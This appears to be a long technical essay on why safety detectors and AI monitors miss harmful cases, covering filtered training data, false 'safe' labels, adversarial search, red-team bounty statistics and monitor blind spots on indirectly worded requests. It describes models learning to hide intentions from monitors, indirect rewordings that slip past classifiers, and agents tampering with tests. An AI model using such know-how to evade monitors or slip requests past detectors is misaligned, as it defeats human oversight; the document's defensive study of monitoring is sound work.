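A model can earn more reward by evading a monitor than by failing honestly. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 point if the monitor catches it cheating. On a problem it cannot solve honestly, it gets 0 points for failing, 0 for cheating and getting caught, and 1 for cheating undetected. Training will favour undetected cheating if the model ever produces it. OpenAI's 2025 study of monitoring reasoning models found that penalising a model during training based on a monitor's verdict on its written reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave.

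Once a model has been trained against a monitor, a fall in the number of flags no longer shows that its behaviour has improved, because training can reduce either the harm or the monitor's recall. If the company trains its assistant against its detector and the harmful exchanges flagged fall from 600 a day to 60, the assistant may be producing fewer of them, or the detector may be missing a larger share.

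| | Before training | After, if the assistant behaves better | After, if it evades the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Missed | 400 | 40 | 940 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 6% |

Reviewers of flagged exchanges would see the same 60 in both cases. Retraining the detector on those 60 would not help much in the second case, because they are in the old style, which the detector still recognises. Reviewing exchanges at random could find some of the other 940.

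The company could keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to measure behaviour. It would then have to avoid using that monitor's flag rate to choose between versions of the assistant, because picking the least-flagged of 50 versions is a form of best-of-*n* and can also favour the version that best evades the monitor.

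## Filtered and self-labelled training data

A detector can also miss harm because of its training data, even when no one is trying to evade it. The company's detector might pass the bail script for several reasons. The language model it is built on may have learned from text with fraud scripts removed. The examples that people labelled for the detector may have included fraudulent emails but no phone scripts. Or the company may have reused exchanges the detector had passed, including earlier bail scripts, as examples of safe ones. These defects need different repairs. Adding a few labelled phone scripts could fill a gap in the detector's examples, but it would not remove thousands of wrong labels.

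### Misses with a "safe" label

A team that needs harmless examples can draw on the 998,000 exchanges that pass the detector each day, 99.96% of which are harmless. If the company labels them all safe, the 400 harmful exchanges the detector missed that day enter the next training set as safe examples. Those 400 are only 0.04% of the labels but 40% of the day's harmful exchanges.

A wrong label does more damage than a missing one, as with card fraud that nobody disputes. The bail script scored 0.31. With the correct label, its cross-entropy gradient with respect to *z* is −0.69, so training raises the score. With the label "safe", the gradient is +0.31, so training lowers the score of the bail script and similar exchanges. In much the same way, a detector that learns what is normal from live traffic learns to treat the harmful exchanges it misses as normal.

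The damage depends on how the misses are distributed. If the detector flags nine in ten fraudulent emails, most of their labels are correct, and retraining will probably still teach it to flag such emails. But it passes every phone script, so all 30 harmful ones each day are labelled "safe". A detector that fitted those labels perfectly would give every phone script a score of zero.

Random review does not solve this if the company keeps the default labels. Suppose it reviews 2% of passed exchanges and gives each reviewed label a weight of 50. The two phone scripts reviewed each day then count as 100, of which 30 are harmful on average. But the 98 unreviewed scripts also count, all as safe, so the detector learns a harm rate of 30/198, or 15%. With a cut-off of 20%, it would keep passing the category. If the company deletes the default labels, the estimate becomes the correct 30/100.

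### A base model that has seen little harm

Most text detectors start from a language model already trained on an enormous collection of text, called its pretraining data. Developers often remove harmful text from this collection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists sexual and other "not safe for work" content among the material its developers filtered out. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, reports that they most often target hateful or toxic text and explicit sexual content, the same material that content classifiers have to recognise.

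Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that this filtering weakens detection. They pretrained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. For the toxicity experiments, they removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective, a widely used classifier that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. They then trained each model to identify toxic text using the same labelled examples, so any consistent difference in the results had to come from the pretraining data.

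The measure of identification is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table shows results for C4, a collection of web pages. The changes are averages over several test sets, relative to the model trained on all of C4. The AUC column gives the result on the hardest set, a round of deliberately difficult examples from the hate-speech collection DynaHate.

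| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in identification | AUC on hardest set | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | 85.7% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 84.2% | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | 83.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | 81.9% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | 75.6% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter raised the chance of ranking a pair wrongly from 15.8% to 24.4% on the hardest set, but only from 8.9% to 9.8% on ToxiGen, a set of subtle statements about minorities. Most of the increase was therefore on the two DynaHate sets.

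The strictest filter also removed 39% of the data, but a shortage of text probably doesn't explain the result. When Longpre and colleagues removed 54% of C4 for low quality instead of toxicity, identification improved by 1.8%. A change of a point or two on a single test set could be noise, because the paper gives two scores on one set, 91.2% and 93.1%, for models trained on all of C4. AUC also averages over all thresholds, so the company cannot use it to predict how many extra misses to expect at its own threshold.

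### Recognising harm and knowing about it

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up as much as 25% of the training data. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so a loss of clean text could not explain the results. The models became steadily better at identifying toxic statements in ToxiGen. Probes reading the models' internal signals also improved, but when 25% of the data came from 4chan, the average gain was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

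The extra toxic data also made the models' output more toxic, but easier to correct. When 10% of the training data came from 4chan, output toxicity on ToxiGen prompts rose from 41 to 50 on a 100-point scale. Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal signals. Even weak steering reduced the score to 16, compared with 36 for the model trained on clean data. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan data exceeded 10%.

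Two later studies removed knowledge instead of toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. They measured what the models knew and how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. They did not test whether the models could recognise a dangerous request, so the filtering's success provides little evidence about detection.

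Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether models could still recognise the kind of material filtered from their training data. They removed medical material as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, filtering individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. They then trained probes to separate medical tokens from others. Filtered models did only slightly worse than unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as models grew. But when the probes had to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, models trained on token-filtered data did much worse.

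Rathi and Radford explain that a filtered model can recognise medicine as material it has not seen. But toxic text often uses familiar words in a hostile way, and a model that has rarely seen them used this way has less basis for recognising it. This difference would reconcile their result with the earlier toxicity studies.

For a safety detector, though, the harder distinction is usually within a subject, such as between a question about treating botulism and one about producing the toxin. If the detector recognises only that both concern unfamiliar biology, the company must either accept many false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more of the dangerous requests. The evidence on distinctions within medicine comes from models with only 61 million parameters, so scale might help there too.

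Image generators can produce unsafe images even when their training data has been filtered, which is another reason to keep a detector strong. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a generator trained on real web images, with the unsafe ones filtered out, still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. Later fine-tuning reduced the benefit of filtering.

| Study | Change to pretraining data | Effect on detection | Effect on output or knowledge |
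|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Removed toxic text | Worse | Less toxic output |
| Li and colleagues | Added toxic text | Better | More toxic output, but easier to correct |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Removed biological-threat text | Not measured | Much less knowledge |
| Rathi and Radford | Removed medical text | Slightly worse for medicine as a whole, much worse within it | Much less knowledge |
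| *No Safe Dose* | Removed unsafe images | Not measured | Some unsafe output remained |

### A gate that never fired

Even with a good base model, a detector can fail on a kind of case missing from its labelled examples. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) describes an extreme failure in a very small language model (25.7 million parameters) that answers invented cause-and-effect puzzles. The model mistakes a correlation for a cause on some puzzles, so Xun built a gate to recognise them and trigger a correction.

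Xun calibrated the gate on 40 puzzles, nine of which needed correction. In validation, it never fired on a puzzle that did not need correction, and it fired on half of those that did, which can have been only a few cases. Xun then tried the gate on 50 new puzzles that needed correction, and it fired on none of the model's 2,400 answers to these. On puzzles that did not need correction, it fired on 6.9% to 7.3% of answers.

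The gate had learned to recognise the unusual puzzles in the calibration set, but that set did not include the kind it later had to catch. Xun first concluded that the correction didn't help, and only the records of individual answers showed that it had never run. Applying the correction to every puzzle still did not improve the answers enough, so the gate was not the only fault.

The 2,400 answers came from 50 puzzles, so they are closer to 50 independent tests than to 2,400. The gate also triggered a correction instead of judging harm, so there is little reason to expect the same rates from a commercial detector. But the cause could easily occur elsewhere. For example, a detector calibrated on fraudulent emails could show excellent results and then flag no phone scripts.

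Xun recommends reporting how often a gate fires on the cases it is meant for. A count of zero flags among exchanges that people already know to be harmful would reveal a harmful category that the gate misses. The company's total of 2,000 flags a day would not reveal it, and neither would a count of zero among phone scripts, since many harmless categories also have no flags.

### Why the test results look good

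Teams often split one dataset into training and test sets. Any filter or labelling rule they applied before the split affects both.

Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 daily harmful exchanges belong to categories missing from the whole collection, and the detector catches none of them. It catches 600 of the other 900, so measured recall is 67%, while true recall is 60%. If the collection lacked more of the categories that the detector misses, measured recall would be even higher. Teams can look for this weakness by withholding a known category from training but keeping it in the test.

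Default "safe" labels can also make a better detector look worse. Suppose a new detector catches the same 600 harmful exchanges as the old one, plus 200 that the old one missed, with the same 1,400 false alarms. The test data still label those 200 safe, so they count as false alarms.

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 60% | 80% |
| Recall on the test labels | 100% | 100% |
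| True precision | 30% | 36% |
| Precision on the test labels | 30% | 27% |

An engineer comparing the test results would reject the new detector for raising 200 extra false alarms, all of which are really catches.

The toxicity experiments have a milder version of this problem. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the pretraining data and to measure the toxicity of the models' output. If Perspective misses a kind of insult, it stays in the filtered data and does not count as toxic when a model repeats it. The 52% fall in toxic output may therefore overstate the improvement. The identification tests avoid this problem because their labels came from separate collections. The company should likewise draw its test exchanges from raw traffic, before any filtering, and have people label them.

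### What filtering protects

Abandoning filters would improve some detectors but give up a security benefit. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Attackers can usually undo ordinary safety training with a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so they still needed other safeguards.

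With token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest models were as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute.

The case for filtering toxic text is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad knowledge domains than on narrower behaviours. A developer therefore has good reason to remove weapons research from a public model's training data, but should weigh the benefit of removing insults against how much it weakens detection.

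### Giving the detector what the public model lacks

The developer can filter the public model's training data and keep the removed material in a restricted store for training detectors. The main drawback is the security risk. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's hardest task may be collecting good data for restoring dangerous knowledge. The makers of the fairly harmless biology collection in their study reported spending more than $200,000 on it and its companion datasets. Stealing a well-organised store of truly dangerous material would spare an attacker that work. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents they had filtered out. A store therefore needs tight access limits and a record of who uses it. The law may also forbid keeping some material.

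The store will also lack any harmful text that the filter missed, and it will include some harmless text that the filter caught. In the last stage of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining, a keyword filter removed 9.36% of documents. Adding a classifier to check the matches reduced this to 4.96%, so the classifier judged nearly half of them acceptable. The developer would need people to label a sample of the store before training on it, and another sample of the text the filter didn't remove.

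Labelled examples from the store may not fully compensate for a filtered base, since Longpre and colleagues' filtered models did worse even after training on the same labels. Building the detector on an unfiltered base addresses this, but it means training and guarding a second model. It also rules out some of the detectors that need the least extra compute. The probes in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cascades use signals that the guarded model already computes, so if that model was trained on filtered data, the detector has a filtered base too.

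Two measures could reduce the cost. First, Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train removed material back into a filtered model for trusted users, without retraining from scratch. The developer could do the same to a private copy and build its detector on that. Second, the detector's base can be small. Rathi and Radford's medical-text classifier used a specialised base with 224 million parameters and scored 0.894 on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 0.812 for a general model with 395 million. A small classifier would also be less useful to a thief than a large model that can write instructions.

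Synthetic examples can fill a category where the company has few real cases. A language model writes harmful and harmless variations, and people check a sample. The generator must be able to write accurately about the subject. When Rathi and Radford asked one of their filtered models how adults get botulism, its answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Examples from such a model would teach a detector nothing about botulism. A generator that can write accurately about the subject creates new dangerous text, which needs the same protection as the restricted store. The detector may also learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the harm, so the company should keep its real examples for testing.

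### Treating passed exchanges as unlabelled

The remedy for false "safe" labels is to treat passed exchanges as unlabelled. Positive–unlabelled learning trains a classifier on confirmed examples of one class and unlabelled examples that could belong to either class. For the company, the confirmed positives are the 600 harmful exchanges that reviewers found, and the unlabelled examples are the 998,000 passed exchanges.

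Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published a simple version in 2008. It assumes that every positive has the same chance, *c*, of getting a label. Then

chance that an exchange is harmful = chance that it has a "harmful" label / *c*.

If reviewers had found a random 60% of all harmful exchanges, they would have labelled 18% of the exchanges "harmful" in a category with a 30% harm rate, and dividing 18% by 0.6 would give the correct 30%.

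The company's labels do not meet this assumption, because the detector chose which exchanges reviewers would see. No phone script is labelled "harmful", so dividing by 0.6 leaves the estimate for phone scripts at zero. If half the exchanges in another category are harmful and the detector flags every harmful one, the formula raises a correct estimate of 50% to 83%. The company also cannot calculate *c*, which is the detector's recall, from flagged exchanges.

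Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, tackled the reverse problem of finding false alarms among the actions that monitors of AI agents had flagged. In four combinations of monitor and dataset, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were false. Their known safe examples had all passed the monitor, whereas the safe examples they were looking for had all been flagged, so a classifier trained naively on this data would learn to copy the monitor's decisions.

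The method makes the known safe examples resemble cases near the monitor's boundary, and it penalises the classifier less for ranking a plausible false alarm as safe. The top 5% of its ranking contained a third more false alarms than the top 5% from the strongest of eight existing methods. Its average precision across the whole ranking was 0.64. A random order would score about the share of alarms that are false, between 0.39 and 0.58, so the improvement is useful but moderate.

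The company could reverse the method by adapting its confirmed harmful exchanges to resemble those just below the threshold, then ranking passed exchanges for review. This would be harder, because about half of Yan and colleagues' alarms were false, while only one in 2,500 passed exchanges is harmful. The approach would probably find variations on known fraud before new kinds. Training needs no labels on passed exchanges, but the company would still have to label a random sample of them to learn whether the ranking had found most of the misses or only the familiar ones.

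## Searching for misses on purpose

Random review finds misses only as often as users produce them, and a ranking built from confirmed cases mostly finds more of the same. A team can also write harmful exchanges itself and see which ones its detector passes. This is adversarial search, and it works as a loop:

1. Propose inputs that might be harmful and that the detector might pass.
2. Run the detector and keep the inputs it passes.
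3. Get a true label for each one from a source other than the detector.
4. Add the confirmed misses to the training data and retrain.
5. Search again with the retrained detector as the target.

Suppose the company's staff write 200 variations on the bail script. The detector passes 180 of them, and reviewers confirm that 150 of those are harmful. The staff have found 150 misses in an afternoon, while random review of 2% of passed traffic finds about eight a day.

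How far a team can trust the loop depends on the third step. If the detector supplied the labels, it would mark each of its misses harmless, and the search would end immediately without finding any.

### A loop with exact labels

The loop works best where a computer can calculate the right answer. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to recognise dangerous states in machines such as quadcopters and cars under cruise control. A state is dangerous if the machine could reach an unsafe condition from it within a set time. A miss is a dangerous state that the network classifies as safe.

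For predictable machines, a simulator runs the state forward to show what happens. For the others, a solver tries to prove that the machine cannot reach an unsafe condition and, if that fails, tries to prove that it can. Both attempts could fail, but this never happened in the experiments.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates. It looks for states that minimise

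1 / (8 × (score − label)²).

A dangerous state has a label of 1. If the network scores it 0.9, the formula gives 12.5. At a score of 0.4 the formula gives 0.35, and at 0.1 it gives 0.15. The search therefore moves towards the dangerous states that the network most confidently classifies as safe, which random sampling would rarely reach. The search also finds false alarms, but the researchers retrained only on the misses.

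On three of the four machines tested, the number of misses the loop found fell from hundreds or thousands to zero within five to ten rounds, with slightly more false alarms. On the fourth, a model of a car's powertrain, the search was still finding about 70 misses a round after 150 rounds. In tests on 10,000 states, the powertrain network's misses fell from 33 to 15 while its false alarms rose from 48 to 289, or about 13 extra false alarms for each miss removed. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.34 instead cut the misses to 21 and added roughly two false alarms for each miss removed. A team should therefore try a lower threshold before it builds a search loop, although removing the remaining misses would probably add more false alarms per miss.

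Phan and colleagues also prove that the loop converges to a network with no misses, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof makes two assumptions:

- In every round, the network correctly classifies all the dangerous states in its training data, and its false-alarm rate on those data is no higher than on new states.
- The search always finds a miss if one exists.

The proof starts from a general result in learning theory, which limits the error rate on new cases to the error rate on the training data plus a term *f*(*m*). This term shrinks to zero as the number of training examples, *m*, grows. Errors consist of misses and false alarms, so

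misses_new + false alarms_new ≤ misses_train + false alarms_train + *f*(*m*).

By the first assumption, there are no misses on the training data, and the false alarms there are no more frequent than on new states. That leaves

misses_new ≤ *f*(*m*).

By the second assumption, the search keeps adding examples for as long as any miss remains, so the miss rate goes to zero.

The proof depends mostly on the second assumption. If a search always finds a miss when there is one, a single empty search already proves that there are none. Phan and colleagues concede that both assumptions may be hard to guarantee. The first probably failed for the powertrain network, since it kept missing dangerous states however many the researchers added. The proof also has a gap, because the result from learning theory applies to training examples drawn at random from the same source as the new cases, whereas the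 search picks its examples for being unusual.

### Labels that come with the test case

Fuzzing an automatic answer checker is nearly as easy, because an engineer can spoil a correct answer and know that the result is wrong. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed checkers for arithmetic, for commands that a model sends to other software, and for short programs. Ray wrote a careless and a strict version of each, generated several kinds of wrong answers, and recorded where the two versions disagreed. The strict checkers accepted no wrong answers, while the careless ones accepted 83% of those in arithmetic, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs.

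These percentages depend on the search as much as on the checkers. In a further test, 51% of the arithmetic cases fooled the careless checker but not the strict one. Ray then kept the successful cases and varied them, and after one round the figure rose to 100%, although the checker had not changed.

Ray also ran some of the cases through existing open-source checkers.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Cases it could read |
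|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| Checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | None tested | 0 of 80 |

In all ten of math-verify's wrong acceptances, the right number appears somewhere in the response but is never marked as the final answer. Whether that counts as an error depends on the task's rules, and Ray calls it a mismatch with a stricter standard. The SymPy-based checker accepted none of these responses, but it could read fewer formats. The perfect result in the last row means almost nothing, because jsonschema could not read any of the 80 cases. A team whose search finds no misses should first check that the detector processed the inputs.

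### When people supply the labels

People have to read a phone script to judge whether it is harmful, because no simulator can calculate that. Reading takes time, and people disagree about borderline cases. The label may also depend on what the assistant would reply. Using another language model as the judge is quicker, but the search then finds cases where the detector and the judge disagree, and some of those will be the judge's mistakes.

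*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with human labels by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers chose a task that most people can judge, which was to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any character. One model wrote continuations, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. The researchers wanted the classifier to never let an injury through.

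The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote snippets that they considered injurious but the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, a language model paraphrased these snippets. In the third, contractors used an editing tool that suggested changes and showed which words most affected the score. People labelled every snippet before it entered the training data, and they judged only 46% of the handwritten ones injurious. Without this check, the rest would have taught the classifier to reject harmless text.

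The training made the classifier harder to fool. The average time a contractor needed to find a miss rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But the classifier showed no visible improvement on ordinary text. In a test of about 100,000 random snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, the original classifier missed two, and the classifiers from the three later rounds missed three, two and two.

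These counts are too small to show whether the training helped. Two misses out of 2,447 are compatible with a true rate from 0.01% to 0.3%. To collect 100 misses at that rate, the researchers would have needed about five million snippets, each read by at least two people.

The low miss rate also depended heavily on a very cautious threshold. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, which mattered little because the story model could write another. The same rejection rate would give the company about 250,000 false alarms a day.

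The time needed to find a miss also depends on who is searching. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that somebody had died earlier, especially against the later classifiers. When the researchers used the same tool, they found misses with direct, obvious injuries, partly because they searched differently. The 26-minute figure is therefore specific to those contractors and how they searched. Some of the gain may also have come from the classifier learning to recognise the tool's editing style.

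### What red-team counts can tell

Anthropic has run much larger searches by paying outsiders to attack the classifiers that guard its models against weapons-related requests. Testers try to find one method that gets detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers scores at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

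The table adds 95% intervals to their counts. For a count of two, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2 expected discoveries, because a count of two would be too surprising if the expected number were outside that range.

| System | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
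| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The intervals overlap heavily. If the second system were as weak as the first, testers would still have found two or fewer of the combined 15 weaknesses in it about 25% of the time. The corresponding chance is 11% for the cascade and 15% for the production version. Together, the three newer systems had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and a total that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, but we can't rank them against each other from these counts.

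The true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show, because they were calculated as if discoveries were independent, and one skilled tester may find several. Anthropic also changed the programme between systems. For the last two, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking guides, and moved more of the reward to methods that worked on every question. The maximum payment rose to $35,000. These changes could have raised or lowered the number of discoveries per query.

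No tester in the programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions with the cascade in place. Expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's failure to find one therefore reflected the people, time and tools it had.

None of these figures is a miss rate. One weakness may take thousands of queries to develop, and a method that gets only four answers is not counted, although each of those answers is a miss. A low average miss rate also does not rule out a serious weakness. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, yet one method found in a public contest still worked across many questions. Counts from different companies are even harder to compare because developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious such a method is, as Anthropic pointed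 out when it proposed a severity scale for its Fable 5 model.

### Requests the assistant would answer

A search should concentrate on misses that lead to harm. Missing a harmful request does little damage if the assistant refuses it. Suppose the company has been counting harmful requests as harmful exchanges even when its assistant refused them.

| | Assistant refused | Assistant answered | Total |
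|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Missed | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Recall | 77% | 20% | 60% |

The overall recall of 60% would hide the fact that the detector catches only a fifth of the requests that produce a harmful answer.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found a gap of this kind in real monitors. Karne used a language model to write an indirect, a plain and a blunt version of each of 647 harmful requests from public collections. Two models, one of which had also done the rewriting, checked that the versions asked for the same thing, and people checked a sample. Karne then sent every version to the chat model Gemma-4-31B eight times. The model answered 340 of the requests at least once when they were indirect, 71 when plain and 12 when blunt.

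Seven monitors scored the same requests, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The first two columns of figures are for the indirect versions. The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them in a softer version, and the last column counts how many of these got past the monitor.

| Monitor | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Let through, of 344 |
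|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The first four monitors read the text of the request, and the other three read Gemma's internal signals. Every monitor did worse on the requests the model answered, though the gap was small for gpt-oss-safeguard. A 1% false-alarm rate is also generous compared with the company's 0.14%. With thresholds that flagged only 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the monitors let through between 298 and all 344 requests.

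Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original request, and both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344. This is evidence against the explanation that the model answers only milder requests, which the monitors rightly don't flag. The gap also appeared in all eight categories of harm when Karne combined the four text monitors. The gap was smaller with a second chat model, where gpt-oss-safeguard caught answered and refused indirect requests about equally often.

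The likely cause is that the chat model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this inside Qwen3Guard by measuring the average difference in its internal signals between blunt and indirect versions. Adding that difference to indirect requests, without changing the text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference measured on harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The monitor was therefore responding at least partly to bluntness itself.

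The study cannot show how common such misses are, because a language model wrote most of the versions and real users may word their requests differently. All the requests were also single messages in English. But a company could apply the same measurement to its own collection of harmful requests by sending each one to its assistant several times and calculating the detector's recall only on the requests the assistant answers.

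### Why a second monitor may miss the same things

Teams often run several monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it. The best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor, but it also flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. With its threshold loosened to flag a similar share of ordinary prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard did nearly as well alone, letting through 116. When pairs could flag at most 1% of ordinary prompts, even the best pair did worse than the best single monitor, letting through 163.

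In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. The excess was fairly small. If the best pair's misses had been independent, the pair would still have let through 149 requests, hardly better than 153. It mattered more that each monitor in a pair had to raise its threshold to leave room for the other's false alarms, and that every monitor was already weak on this kind of request, missing between 44% and 93% of the 344.

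A second monitor may help more if it has different evidence. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that asks Anthropic's Claude, right after each response, to judge whether the conversation was harmful. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The method runs on real traffic, so it finds misses that occurred in actual use. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

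At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another detector, so they cannot reveal conversations that both miss. A model that answered a request because it seemed harmless may also judge the conversation harmless, although it can now see its own answer, which none of Karne's monitors could see. On the company's traffic, a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, so the company would need to rank the flags before people read them.

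### Training on matched wordings

Karne then used the requests that had exposed the gap to try to close it, retraining Qwen3Guard on 450 of them and testing it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. Each version had a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training data | Recall, answered requests | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, harmless requests with violent words | Recall, 24 other test sets |
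|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

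Hard negatives are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and engineers add them to reduce false alarms. Here they cut recall from 42% to 4% because the training data mostly paired indirect wording with safe labels. Only about 2% of the original harmful requests were indirect, while the hard negatives were mostly indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled safe. If the ordinary prompts were plainly worded, roughly 4% of the indirect examples in that training set were harmful. The monitor could lower its loss by learning that indirect requests are safe.

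Training on harmful requests in all three wordings taught the monitor the opposite shortcut. Nearly every indirect example was now harmful, so the monitor flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests. When the harmless requests also came in all three wordings, only half of the indirect examples were harmful, so the wording no longer predicted the label.

Adding hard negatives to this matched set kept recall on the held-out requests at 91% but eliminated the improvement on the other test sets. Much of that loss came from requests framed as persuasion, where recall fell from 36% to 4%. The hard negatives had again introduced a style that appeared mainly under one label.

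The rise from 24% to 89% probably overstates what the training would achieve in use, because the same language model rewrote the training and test requests. The rise from 44% to 55% on unrelated test sets is a better guide. Retraining also made the monitor much worse at recognising harmless questions containing violent words, such as how to kill a computer process. Karne halved this error rate, to 4.8%, by adding harmless requests of this type in all three wordings and penalising changes to the monitor's scores on harmless text, but recall on persuasion fell by 13 percentage points.

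The company could apply the same principle to the 150 bail scripts its staff found. If it added only those to the training data, the detector might learn that any phone script is harmful. The company should also add harmless scripts with similar wording, such as a charity's call to donors or the novelist's scene.

### When nobody can say whether it is a miss

Labeling is harder for monitors of AI agents, though some look for a concrete outcome, such as an agent deleting files or copying secret data. A test environment can record whether that happened, so if an attack succeeds and the monitor doesn't flag it, the monitor clearly missed it.

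Other classifiers look for misaligned behaviour, in which an agent knowingly acts against its developer's rules. If an agent leaves a security flaw in a program and describes it as an opportunity in its written reasoning, any reader would call the flaw deliberate. People searching for misses will soon try a version without that reasoning. The classifier passes it, but the flaw could now be an honest mistake, so reviewers can't say whether the classifier missed anything. The harder people search, the more of their results are ambiguous. Redwood's contractors drifted towards borderline cases in the same way, even though injury is much easier to judge than intention.

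It may be unclear whose intention the label should describe. In a staged attack, a person chooses the goal and a model carries it out because it was told to, so the record does not come from an agent that decided to misbehave.

Developers can still use such a classifier on real work. They can review what it flags to measure its precision and collect clear cases, such as an agent that tampers with a test and later admits breaking the rules. They can also check recall on a varied set of real and invented examples, but this covers only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. If they need a stronger test, they should define the monitor's task by an outcome that a test environment can record.

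### What a search result is worth

Suppose the company's staff spend a week searching and find 150 misses among phone scripts and five among questions about drugs. The company can't conclude from this that phone scripts cause 30 times as many misses in real traffic. The staff may have spent four days on phone scripts because the first attempts worked. The company also can't add these cases to its estimate of daily misses, because inverse-probability weighting requires each case's probability of selection, and an invented case has none.

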